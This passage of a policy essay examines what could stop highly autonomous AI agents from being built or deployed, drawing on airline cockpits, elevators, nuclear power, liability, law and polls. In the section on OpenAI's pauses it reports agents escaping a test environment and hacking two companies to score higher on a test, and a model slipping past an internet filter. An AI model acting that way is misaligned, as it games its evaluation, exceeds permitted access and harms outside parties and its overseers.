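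The finding applies to today's cockpits and could change, because manufacturers did not give the researchers details of all their planned equipment. The researchers also expected no economic benefit under existing limits on pilots' working hours. Manufacturers want fewer pilots on long flights, but this would probably require longer shifts. Without longer shifts, airlines would pay for new equipment and training and get little in return.

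Human review is easy to justify when a mistake can kill hundreds of people. Suppose a second pilot costs $2,000 per flight and a crash causes $2 billion in losses. By the earlier formula, *c*·*p*·*L* > *r*, the second pilot is worth paying for if they prevent more than one crash per million flights. A computer could fly almost every flight perfectly and still be unable to replace the second pilot, because it would also have to match them in the rare emergencies where it has the least experience.

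Airport Technology's *EASA suspends single pilot operations* reports that pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association, also resisted the idea. The association welcomed the findings as a "reality check", according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. EASA called single-pilot flying "not foreseeable in the next decade". The unions have jobs to protect, but the researchers confirmed many of their safety concerns. Passengers may object too, since most Americans in YouGov's poll would refuse to fly without human oversight.

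Earlier disputes over smaller crews did end. Airliners once carried a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer, and airlines dropped each as equipment took over the work. American pilots fought to keep a third crew member until a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly the new jets safely. The current stall at two pilots affects large airliners worldwide, and it will probably last at least until a machine can do the second pilot's job in an emergency.

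### How elevators lost their operators

Elevators did become autonomous, but it took more than 60 years. Boston engineer John Clark patented a push-button elevator in 1886. The rider had to hold the button down until the car reached the right floor. In 1891 Andrew Coyle of Washington, D.C., proposed a version with a button for each floor, which the rider had to press only once. A switch under the passengers' feet disabled the buttons on every landing to stop people outside from taking control of an occupied car, so the elevator could serve only one person or group at a time.

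In Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, architectural historian Lee Gray writes that the first operatorless elevators went into private homes and then small apartment buildings. They were fine for a house but useless for a busy office building. Earlier in the series, Gray attributes this limit to the primitive state of circuit design.

Tall buildings could not use operatorless elevators until the technology improved. *The Evolution of Elevators*, by Nichols of the elevator maker Otis, dates the main steps: electronic signal control in 1924, automatic doors in 1948, and the first operatorless elevator in 1950, at an office building in Dallas. Homes had used elevators without operators for decades by then, so Nichols presumably means the first in a large commercial building.

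The U.S. Census Bureau recorded how many people worked as elevator operators:

| Year | Operators (thousands) |
|---:|---:|
| 1920 | 41 |
| 1930 | 68 |
| 1940 | 87 |
| 1950 | 97 |
| 1960 | 77 |
| 1970 | 37 |

The number of elevator operators more than doubled in the 30 years before 1950, even though push-button elevators already existed. It then fell by 62% in 20 years. The economist James Bessen, writing for the Japanese research institute RIETI, says automation appears to have eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, that of elevator operator.

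Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* recounts that many passengers struggled in the 1950s when they had to work the elevator themselves, and that Westinghouse and Otis developed recorded messages to help them. Passengers' discomfort may have delayed the switch to automatic elevators by a few years, but it can't explain most of the 60-year wait. For much of that time, automatic elevators could not handle the traffic in a busy building.

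The change was gradual even after 1950. In 1960, ten years after the Dallas elevator opened, there were still about four-fifths as many operators as at the peak. Many building owners hadn't replaced their old elevators yet, which someone looking at that figure might have mistaken for little interest in automatic ones.

### Does blocking use also slow development?

Resistance to nuclear power had an effect that lasted beyond the plants it stopped. As manufacturers produce more of something, they usually learn to make it more cheaply. Often the cost falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles:

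*C* = *C*₀·(*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*k*)

Here *C*₀ is the cost when total production is *Q*₀, *C* is the cost when it has grown to *Q*, and *k* measures how fast producers learn. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings bring it down to 51% of *C*₀ (0.8³). If opponents halt production after one doubling, the cost stays at 80% of *C*₀, and they can then cite the high cost as a reason not to build.

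According to AI Impacts, reactor costs followed a curve like this until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then led to fewer plants and fewer small-scale experiments with new designs, so builders had fewer chances to learn. Learning can resume when construction does. *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, from AEI, a think tank that supports more nuclear power, credits experience from the first of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia with making the second much cheaper.

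AI Impacts is very unsure whether the same would happen with AI. Developers might be able to build dangerous systems with little deployment, and it is hard to say where testing ends and deployment begins. Using safe systems could also teach developers how to build dangerous ones.

The histories of elevators and airliners suggest that whether opposition stops a technology depends on whether its makers can learn from a version that people still accept. Reactor builders learned mostly by building reactors, which their opponents prevented. Elevator makers could develop automatic controls in homes, and in larger buildings where an operator was still on board. EASA intends something similar for cockpits. It will concentrate on advanced equipment for aircraft with two pilots, and will consider smaller crews only if experience with those aircraft shows that the equipment improves safety.

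AI agents are more like elevators than reactors in this respect. A developer that couldn't sell unsupervised agents could still sell supervised ones, study their mistakes and use the income to train better models. It could also train agents in test environments without any customers. But it would learn little from an agent that stops for approval every hour about how that agent would behave if left alone for a week. A ban on unsupervised agents would therefore probably slow the final steps towards high autonomy more than the earlier ones. A ban on selling any AI agents would be closer to what happened with nuclear power, because developers would also lose income and experience with customers.

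Even restraint as effective as Italy's rejection of nuclear power might not be enough for AI. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a country that closes its plants reduces the problem even if its neighbours keep theirs. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, other countries' refusals to build one would matter little if one country went ahead, as France did with reactors.

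## Would AI developers build autonomous agents for their own use?

An AI developer can use a new agent in its own work without finding a customer, whereas Concorde needed airlines to buy it and each nuclear reactor needed approval from regulators. Surveys of consumers and workers don't cover demand from developers, who may have more to gain from autonomy than anyone else.

### Why a research agent is worth most to its maker

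Suppose an agent saves a bank $10 million a year in programmers' time. An AI developer with as many programmers would save $10 million too, but it would also finish its next model sooner. If that model will add $6 billion a year to profits, finishing it a month early is worth $500 million, or 50 times the saving on salaries.

The gain can also compound. If the first model takes 12 months to develop and each model makes work on the next one 25% faster, four generations take about 35 months instead of 48. The bank's gain doesn't compound this way, because the cheaper software it gets from its agents doesn't produce better agents.

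RAND's model attributes gains to AI researchers, and AI developers can capture more of these gains than most firms could because they can keep a discovery secret, build it into their own models and charge for the result. They also pay only what an agent costs to run, and their staff know how to specify research tasks and spot mistakes. OpenAI can let its agents work on its own code without another company's permission, whereas Amazon can block another company's shopping agent.

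The benefit is smaller if agents speed up only part of the work. If coding takes 40% of the time needed to develop a model, and agents make it eight times as fast, the total time falls to 60% + 5% = 65% of what it was. New models then arrive only about 1.5 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the developer then gains more by removing the people who choose experiments and check results than by speeding up coding further.

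### What agents already do inside the companies

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic has set no such date, and its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes recursive self-improvement, in which agents build and train their own successors, as a possible future stage rather than a target. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Lockwood, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it might be only one or two years away.

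By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produces most of the code at major AI companies.

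Agents are better at carrying out research than at choosing what to study. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. There is a gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers, and the score measured how much of that gap the strong model closed. Two human researchers achieved about 23% in a week. The agents achieved 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

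Anthropic also tested its models' judgement. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestions of Anthropic's best model better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that the models' judgement is improving. It doesn't show that they have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

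Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer, also a version of Claude, already checks each proposed change. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. It would have missed the rest, so it is a useful extra check but a risky replacement for human reviewers.

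These figures are also advertising for a product Anthropic sells, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports doubts about where the trend is leading. But the case for demand doesn't depend on the exact speedup. Anthropic's engineers leave most of the code writing to Claude, even though they could write it by hand and the company says it doesn't reward them for producing more lines.

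Developers also use new models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview before its customers did, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release. Some models may never be released. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If the companies kept such models for their own research, customers could not buy the most capable agents in the world.

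### Calls for a slower pace

Many of the people building these systems want a way to slow down. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signers, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

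On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers had to slow down now, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer by helping to build its own successors. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each leading company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis backed the general direction.

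On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Eleven weeks after the September appeal, Congress had passed no new law.

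Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It postponed training its next model from November to January and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to develop the next one, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for everyone.

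### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its systems had escaped a restricted environment. In July it disclosed that agents had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

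OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the first pause. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it improved security and monitoring. It was worried about the July incident, and also that its next model, Astra, might be extremely good at hacking. When the pause ended, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold.

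The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) explains that a research model had found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet. Together, the two pauses lasted less than four weeks.

OpenAI kept releasing products in the meantime. Two weeks after announcing the first pause, it was preparing to release Astra. It had already concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could, with the right tools and access, break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 28 September it delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that this model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised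 behaviour.

Less than a day later, during the second pause, OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Dots needed the user's approval for purchases. Because Dots ran on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the launch was consistent with the pause, which concerned training stronger models. But it shows that a developer can pause its research and still give customers more autonomous agents, particularly when a rival such as Meta already has a popular one.

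The pauses don't show that OpenAI would leave the race if it could. A company that cared only about profit might also stop work after its agents had hacked other businesses, just as a carmaker stops a production line to fix a dangerous fault. OpenAI's continued spending on monitoring is better evidence that it will pay for safety. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored, an expense a rival could avoid by skipping the monitoring.

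### Are the companies trapped?

One explanation is that AI developers are trapped like the two accounting firms, each afraid of falling behind if it slows down alone. Anthropic gave this reason in a June post quoted by Olson and Schechner, warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". In another passage, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company in this position might well try waiting 14 days on its own while asking for a law that made everyone wait 60 days.

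The other explanation is that the companies want the technology and are asking for rules that would help them. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has made two arguments for it. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. If they are trapped, the answer is that their rivals would overtake them if they slowed down. But Anthropic has since postponed a model without waiting for anyone, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't think a six-week delay would ruin the company. One morning's share price can't show much more than that, especially when there were also rumours that Anthropic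 had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

Sacks's second argument is that Amodei's plan amounts to "regulatory capture", in which an industry uses regulation to protect itself from competition. Large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was already ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

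Some of Amodei's other positions are hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both. A compulsory wait between models would also put the greatest burden on the companies with the strongest models, since a start-up that adapts small models for other businesses isn't using them to build a successor. The rest of the plan could be expensive for small firms, depending on which models lawmakers decide to cover.

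If the calls are lobbying, they haven't made the companies popular. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability.

Better evidence would come from situations in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

| Situation | A company that wants everyone to slow down | A company that wants protection from competitors |
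|---|---|---|
| A proposed rule would cost the leading company its lead | Supports it even when it is the leader | Supports it only when someone else is the leader |
| Outside evaluators ask to see training runs | Gives them access and lets them publish what they find | Shows them finished models and controls what they publish |
| Lobbyists meet lawmakers in private | Asks for the same rules as in public | Asks for exemptions and weaker enforcement |
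| Other leading developers verifiably slow down | Slows down too | Uses the chance to get ahead |

We already have some evidence on outside access. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was letting in assessors from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. A company that planned to break a promise to slow down would have good reason to keep such people out, so this favours the first explanation, though less strongly if the companies can limit what the evaluators see. The last test in the table would be the most informative, but no group of leading developers has yet slowed down in a way that others could verify.

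AI companies could want the agents they are building even if competition forces them to move faster than they would like. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he expects great benefits and doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be made safe. An agreement on his terms would therefore only delay automated AI researchers. Some of the companies' employees want to stop training new models entirely, according to VandeHei and Allen, but they don't decide what their employers build.

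### How few buyers are enough?

Let *V* be what an agent is worth in a developer's own research, *S* the profit from selling it, and *F* the cost of developing it. The company gains by building it when

*V* + *S* > *F*.

If the agent costs $10 billion to develop and saves the company $12 billion in research time, the project is profitable even if *S* is zero. A few developers in this position would be enough for highly autonomous agents to exist, regardless of poll results.

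The developer still needs income, or faster research would be worth little to it, but it doesn't have to sell autonomous agents. An automated researcher could improve a chatbot that only gives advice, and customers who would never let an AI act for them might pay for the better advice. Demand for tool AI could therefore finance a highly autonomous agent that the company uses only internally.

Wide deployment still depends on customers. A developer's own agents could help attract them by making later agents cheaper and more reliable, but some people would still want to do a task or make a decision themselves.

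A small number of internal agents can still affect outsiders. Agents that OpenAI was testing internally hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Amodei thinks the damage was small only because those agents had limited abilities. In September he warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

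## What could stop agents that someone will pay for?

A developer that builds agents for its own research needs little help from anyone else. Selling them widely is harder, because customers have to change how they work, other companies have to let the agents into their systems, and somebody has to pay for mistakes. Governments and voters may also object. Each of these obstacles can slow down building agents, deploying them, or running many more of them.

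### Slow organisations

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to take decades to transform the economy. Researchers first invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and better models do little to speed up the later stages. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many of these limits lie outside the AI, so it couldn't overcome them by improving its own design.

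Narayanan, in World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, draws an analogy with the electrification of factories. Many owners first swapped a steam engine for one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. A firm that gives agents to its staff but keeps its old procedures may be at the first stage.

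Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that nearly 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that how much people use a technology, and for what, matters more than how quickly they adopt it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Most American doctors use AI, but often for work such as transcribing notes. In 2024 only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

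Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely because they measure different things, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. The consulting firm McKinsey asks people about their own organisations, many of which are very large, while the payments company Ramp counts the businesses in its data that pay for AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's figure as covering "all businesses", but Ramp's customers may not be typical. The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader range of firms. Willison (2026) charts the Bureau's results by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the totals. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

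| Who measured it | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | A respondent reports regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | The business paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Census Bureau, October 2026, firms with 250 or more staff | The firm used AI in the previous two weeks | 40.7% |
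| Census Bureau, autumn 2026, all firms | The same | 24.6% |

At last count, in November 2025, 17.3% of American firms were using AI. If that share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach half by late 2029.

Most of this use is still shallow. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey last winter saw no effect on their total employment. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills) describes a survey of 2,005 executives by Genpact, which sells AI services. In that survey, 79% of executives said their company regularly used agents, but on average only 49% of recent AI projects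 had delivered the value they expected. The most common obstacle, which 46% mentioned, was finding a use for the time AI saved.

So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast has held up fairly well. But these results don't show that slow organisations are what is holding AI back, since firms would also see little benefit if AI were too unreliable for their work. Programmers have adopted agents much faster. At Anthropic, Claude went from writing a few per cent of new code to more than 80% in about 15 months. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, and the slow adoption of today's weaker systems can't settle that.

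Firms that want agents badly enough can force their adoption. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) quotes a recruiter who has seen some companies replace 20% to 30% of their executives for failing to adapt to AI. New firms can organise their work around agents from the start. If they took 3% of older firms' remaining market share each year, they would need about 23 years to win half the market, but at 10% a year they would need less than seven.

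Slow organisations hold back deployment and scaling, but they do little to stop AI companies from building agents for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they also point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adapt before causing harm.

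### Liability and insurance

Some firms avoid agents because they don't know who would pay for a mistake. Peck reports that banks, for example, fear they would have to cover the cost if an agent spent a customer's money on an unwanted purchase. Rob Hornby, who co-leads the consulting firm AlixPartners, said anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity".

Responsibility is clearest when one company runs the AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

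In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a harder case. A user accepts an AI app's offer to speed up their home internet. The app's agent makes 17 copies of itself and recruits agents based on other companies' models, and together they connect the home through a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and no company accepts the blame. A court would have to work out which agent did what before it could decide whether the user or one of the developers should pay.

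Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own but AIs would run. It could hold property and be sued, and its actions would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. An injured person could then trace an action to the company and its owners. This would make it easier to sue over what agents do, but it could also make agents easier to hire, because a bank may refuse to use an agent unless it knows who will pay for an error and can take that into account.

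Insurance can also replace an uncertain loss with a fixed premium. Suppose an agent pays 100,000 invoices a year, and one payment in a million causes a $1 million loss, as in the earlier example. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so an insurer might charge $150,000. If the agent saves the firm $300,000 a year, the firm gains by buying both the agent and the insurance.

The insurer's job is harder if its clients all use the same model. With 1,000 clients whose errors were unrelated, it would expect about 100 claims a year and rarely more than 130. But a single flaw in a shared model could affect every client at once. The insurer might have no claims for nine years and 1,000 in the tenth, costing $1 billion in a year when it collects $150 million in premiums. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative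 AI from general liability insurance.

Liability mainly limits deployment. It strongly deters companies from using agents in banking and payments, where a mistake can cost a customer money, and deters them less in coding, where the firm using the agent often bears the damage. A determined buyer can ask the developer to cover losses, or keep an employee to approve the agent's actions and take the blame. A company with few assets may deploy an agent without either protection, because it can't lose more than it has.

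### Websites that refuse agents

An agent can't shop for its user at stores that block it. Amazon has tried to block the assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon said before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

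Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out while the case continued, but an appeals court overturned the order on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). In September the court rejected Amazon's further attempt to block the assistant, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

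The ruling depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for using the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact a website directly, might still break the hacking laws. Someone who wants an agent to work for days probably won't want to leave a laptop running, so the agent is likely to run on the developer's servers. The ruling therefore protects the most autonomous agents least. Amazon can also still argue that Perplexity broke its terms of service, and the case isn't over.

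PYMNTS reports that Amazon was still blocking outside agents in October while it built its own. The shopping channel QVC, by contrast, lets agents complete purchases. Walmart lets people choose its products in Google's Gemini, but Walmart's own agent then takes over the basket.

A small shop that refuses agents may lose customers to one that accepts them, but Amazon faces less of that risk. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of consumers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's website. Amazon can probably keep blocking outside agents for years, and a developer can respond by making a deal with Amazon, sending customers elsewhere or disguising its agent. Amazon has no reason to keep out its own agents, so its policy limits which agents people can use there more than how autonomous those agents may become.

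### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating autonomy directly. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its decisions and stop it, and they must be aware that people tend to trust machines too much. These rules don't require anyone to approve each action, so an agent could do a lot of work between human decisions and still comply. They also don't cover military systems, and most coding agents wouldn't count as high-risk.

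Companies don't have to follow these rules yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the other systems they cover.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating whether AI companies have broken consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes its demands for documents. Axios reports that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. The inquiry could lead to penalties or product changes, but it has not limited how autonomous agents can be.

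Several international initiatives began in November 2026. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will promote this "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

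| Measure | What it asks for | Who is bound in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's oversight rules | People who can override and stop high-risk systems | Nobody until December 2027 |
| FTC inquiry | Documents and testimony | The companies and people that receive demands |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents | The signatories have made promises, without deadlines or common limits on risk |
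| UN framework | Management of AI risks, with independent oversight | Nobody, because countries have not agreed on one |
| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents | Nobody, because it is a proposal |

None of these measures currently stops a company from building a highly autonomous agent. The EU's rules will regulate deployment once they apply, and a company could respond by keeping its agents out of high-risk work or by appointing an overseer who rarely intervenes. Amodei's proposed law would regulate building as well as deployment, but Congress has not passed it.

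### Public opposition

Many people object to highly capable AI even if they use today's chatbots. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 US adults by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, 64% opposed building superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or opposed building it at all. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% includes people who would accept such AI once it was safe, so the share who want it never to exist is smaller. But the poll is still evidence of what people want collectively, which sales of AI products can't measure.

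Americans have had few chances to vote on AI itself, but on 3 November 2026 voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on the data centers that house it. Most of these measures would restrict construction in some way. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters almost always sided against the industry. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

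Opponents of data centers mostly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A data center that runs only chatbots causes the same problems as one that runs agents, so votes against data centers show little about what people think of autonomy. These votes restrict the computing that developers need to train models and run many agents at once, but developers can build somewhere else, and people in a town that has banned data centers can still use agents.

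The votes could still make computing more expensive. The computing for Anthropic's research agents cost about $22.50 an hour in the experiment described earlier. If restrictions raised that by 20%, the agents would cost about $27 an hour, still far less than a skilled researcher. A higher price would matter more to someone who would pay only $5 a month for help with the household.

Local opposition may grow into a national movement, as it did with nuclear power. For now, it mainly slows the scaling of agents and tool AI alike.

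### Which brakes could hold under competition?

A rule will hold among competing firms only if those that break it expect to lose more than they gain. In the earlier example, each of two accounting firms gained €3 million a year by adopting agents, whatever its rival did. Suppose a regulator bans them and each year catches a share *q* of the firms that break the ban, fining each one an amount *F*. Both firms will obey if

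*q*·*F* > €3 million.

The EU can fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's high-risk rules. For a €15 million fine to deter companies, the regulator would have to catch more than one offender in five each year.

A duty to review agents' work would be harder to enforce, because firms can break it in secret. The requirement for two pilots works partly because an inspector can see who is in the cockpit. A similar rule for agents would need a way to test whether reviewers catch mistakes, perhaps by occasionally giving them a dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its study. The law also has to cover both firms. If it covers only one, the other will adopt agents and the firm that obeys will lose €5 million a year.

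Organisations that are slow to change will probably only delay agents, because competition rewards the firms that change first. Local votes against data centers also mostly cause delay, as long as other places still welcome them. Amazon could keep blocking outside agents for a long time, but it is developing agents of its own.

Liability could restrain firms for longer, because competitors in the same country usually face the same courts. But it deters firms only from using agents that earn less than they cost in compensation. As agents become more reliable, liability will stop fewer of them, and it may never stop an agent whose worst mistakes would cost more than its owner could pay.

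A law restricting development could stop agents from being built at all, but it would have to cover every country with a leading developer. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could prevent the spread of dangerous AI for long. The main techniques for building AI are widely known and rival states can catch up within months, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Inspectors could check for the huge numbers of specialised chips that the largest training runs need, since chips are harder to hide than software. But they would find it much harder to stop people from turning a model that is already public into an agent.

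## Which conditions predict whether a feasible technology gets built?

Inspectors can find a nuclear reactor far more easily than a copy of an AI model, so restrictions that worked on reactors may fail on AI models. Several scholars have looked for more general reasons why people build some feasible technologies and not others.

### Theories of inevitability and restraint

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) makes the broadest claim, which he calls the "technological completion conjecture": if people don't stop doing science and engineering, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He expects this to include even capabilities that nobody pursues, because progress elsewhere will make them so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture would be false if some possible capability stayed out of reach however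 long people worked on it, or if people could have developed one and never did.

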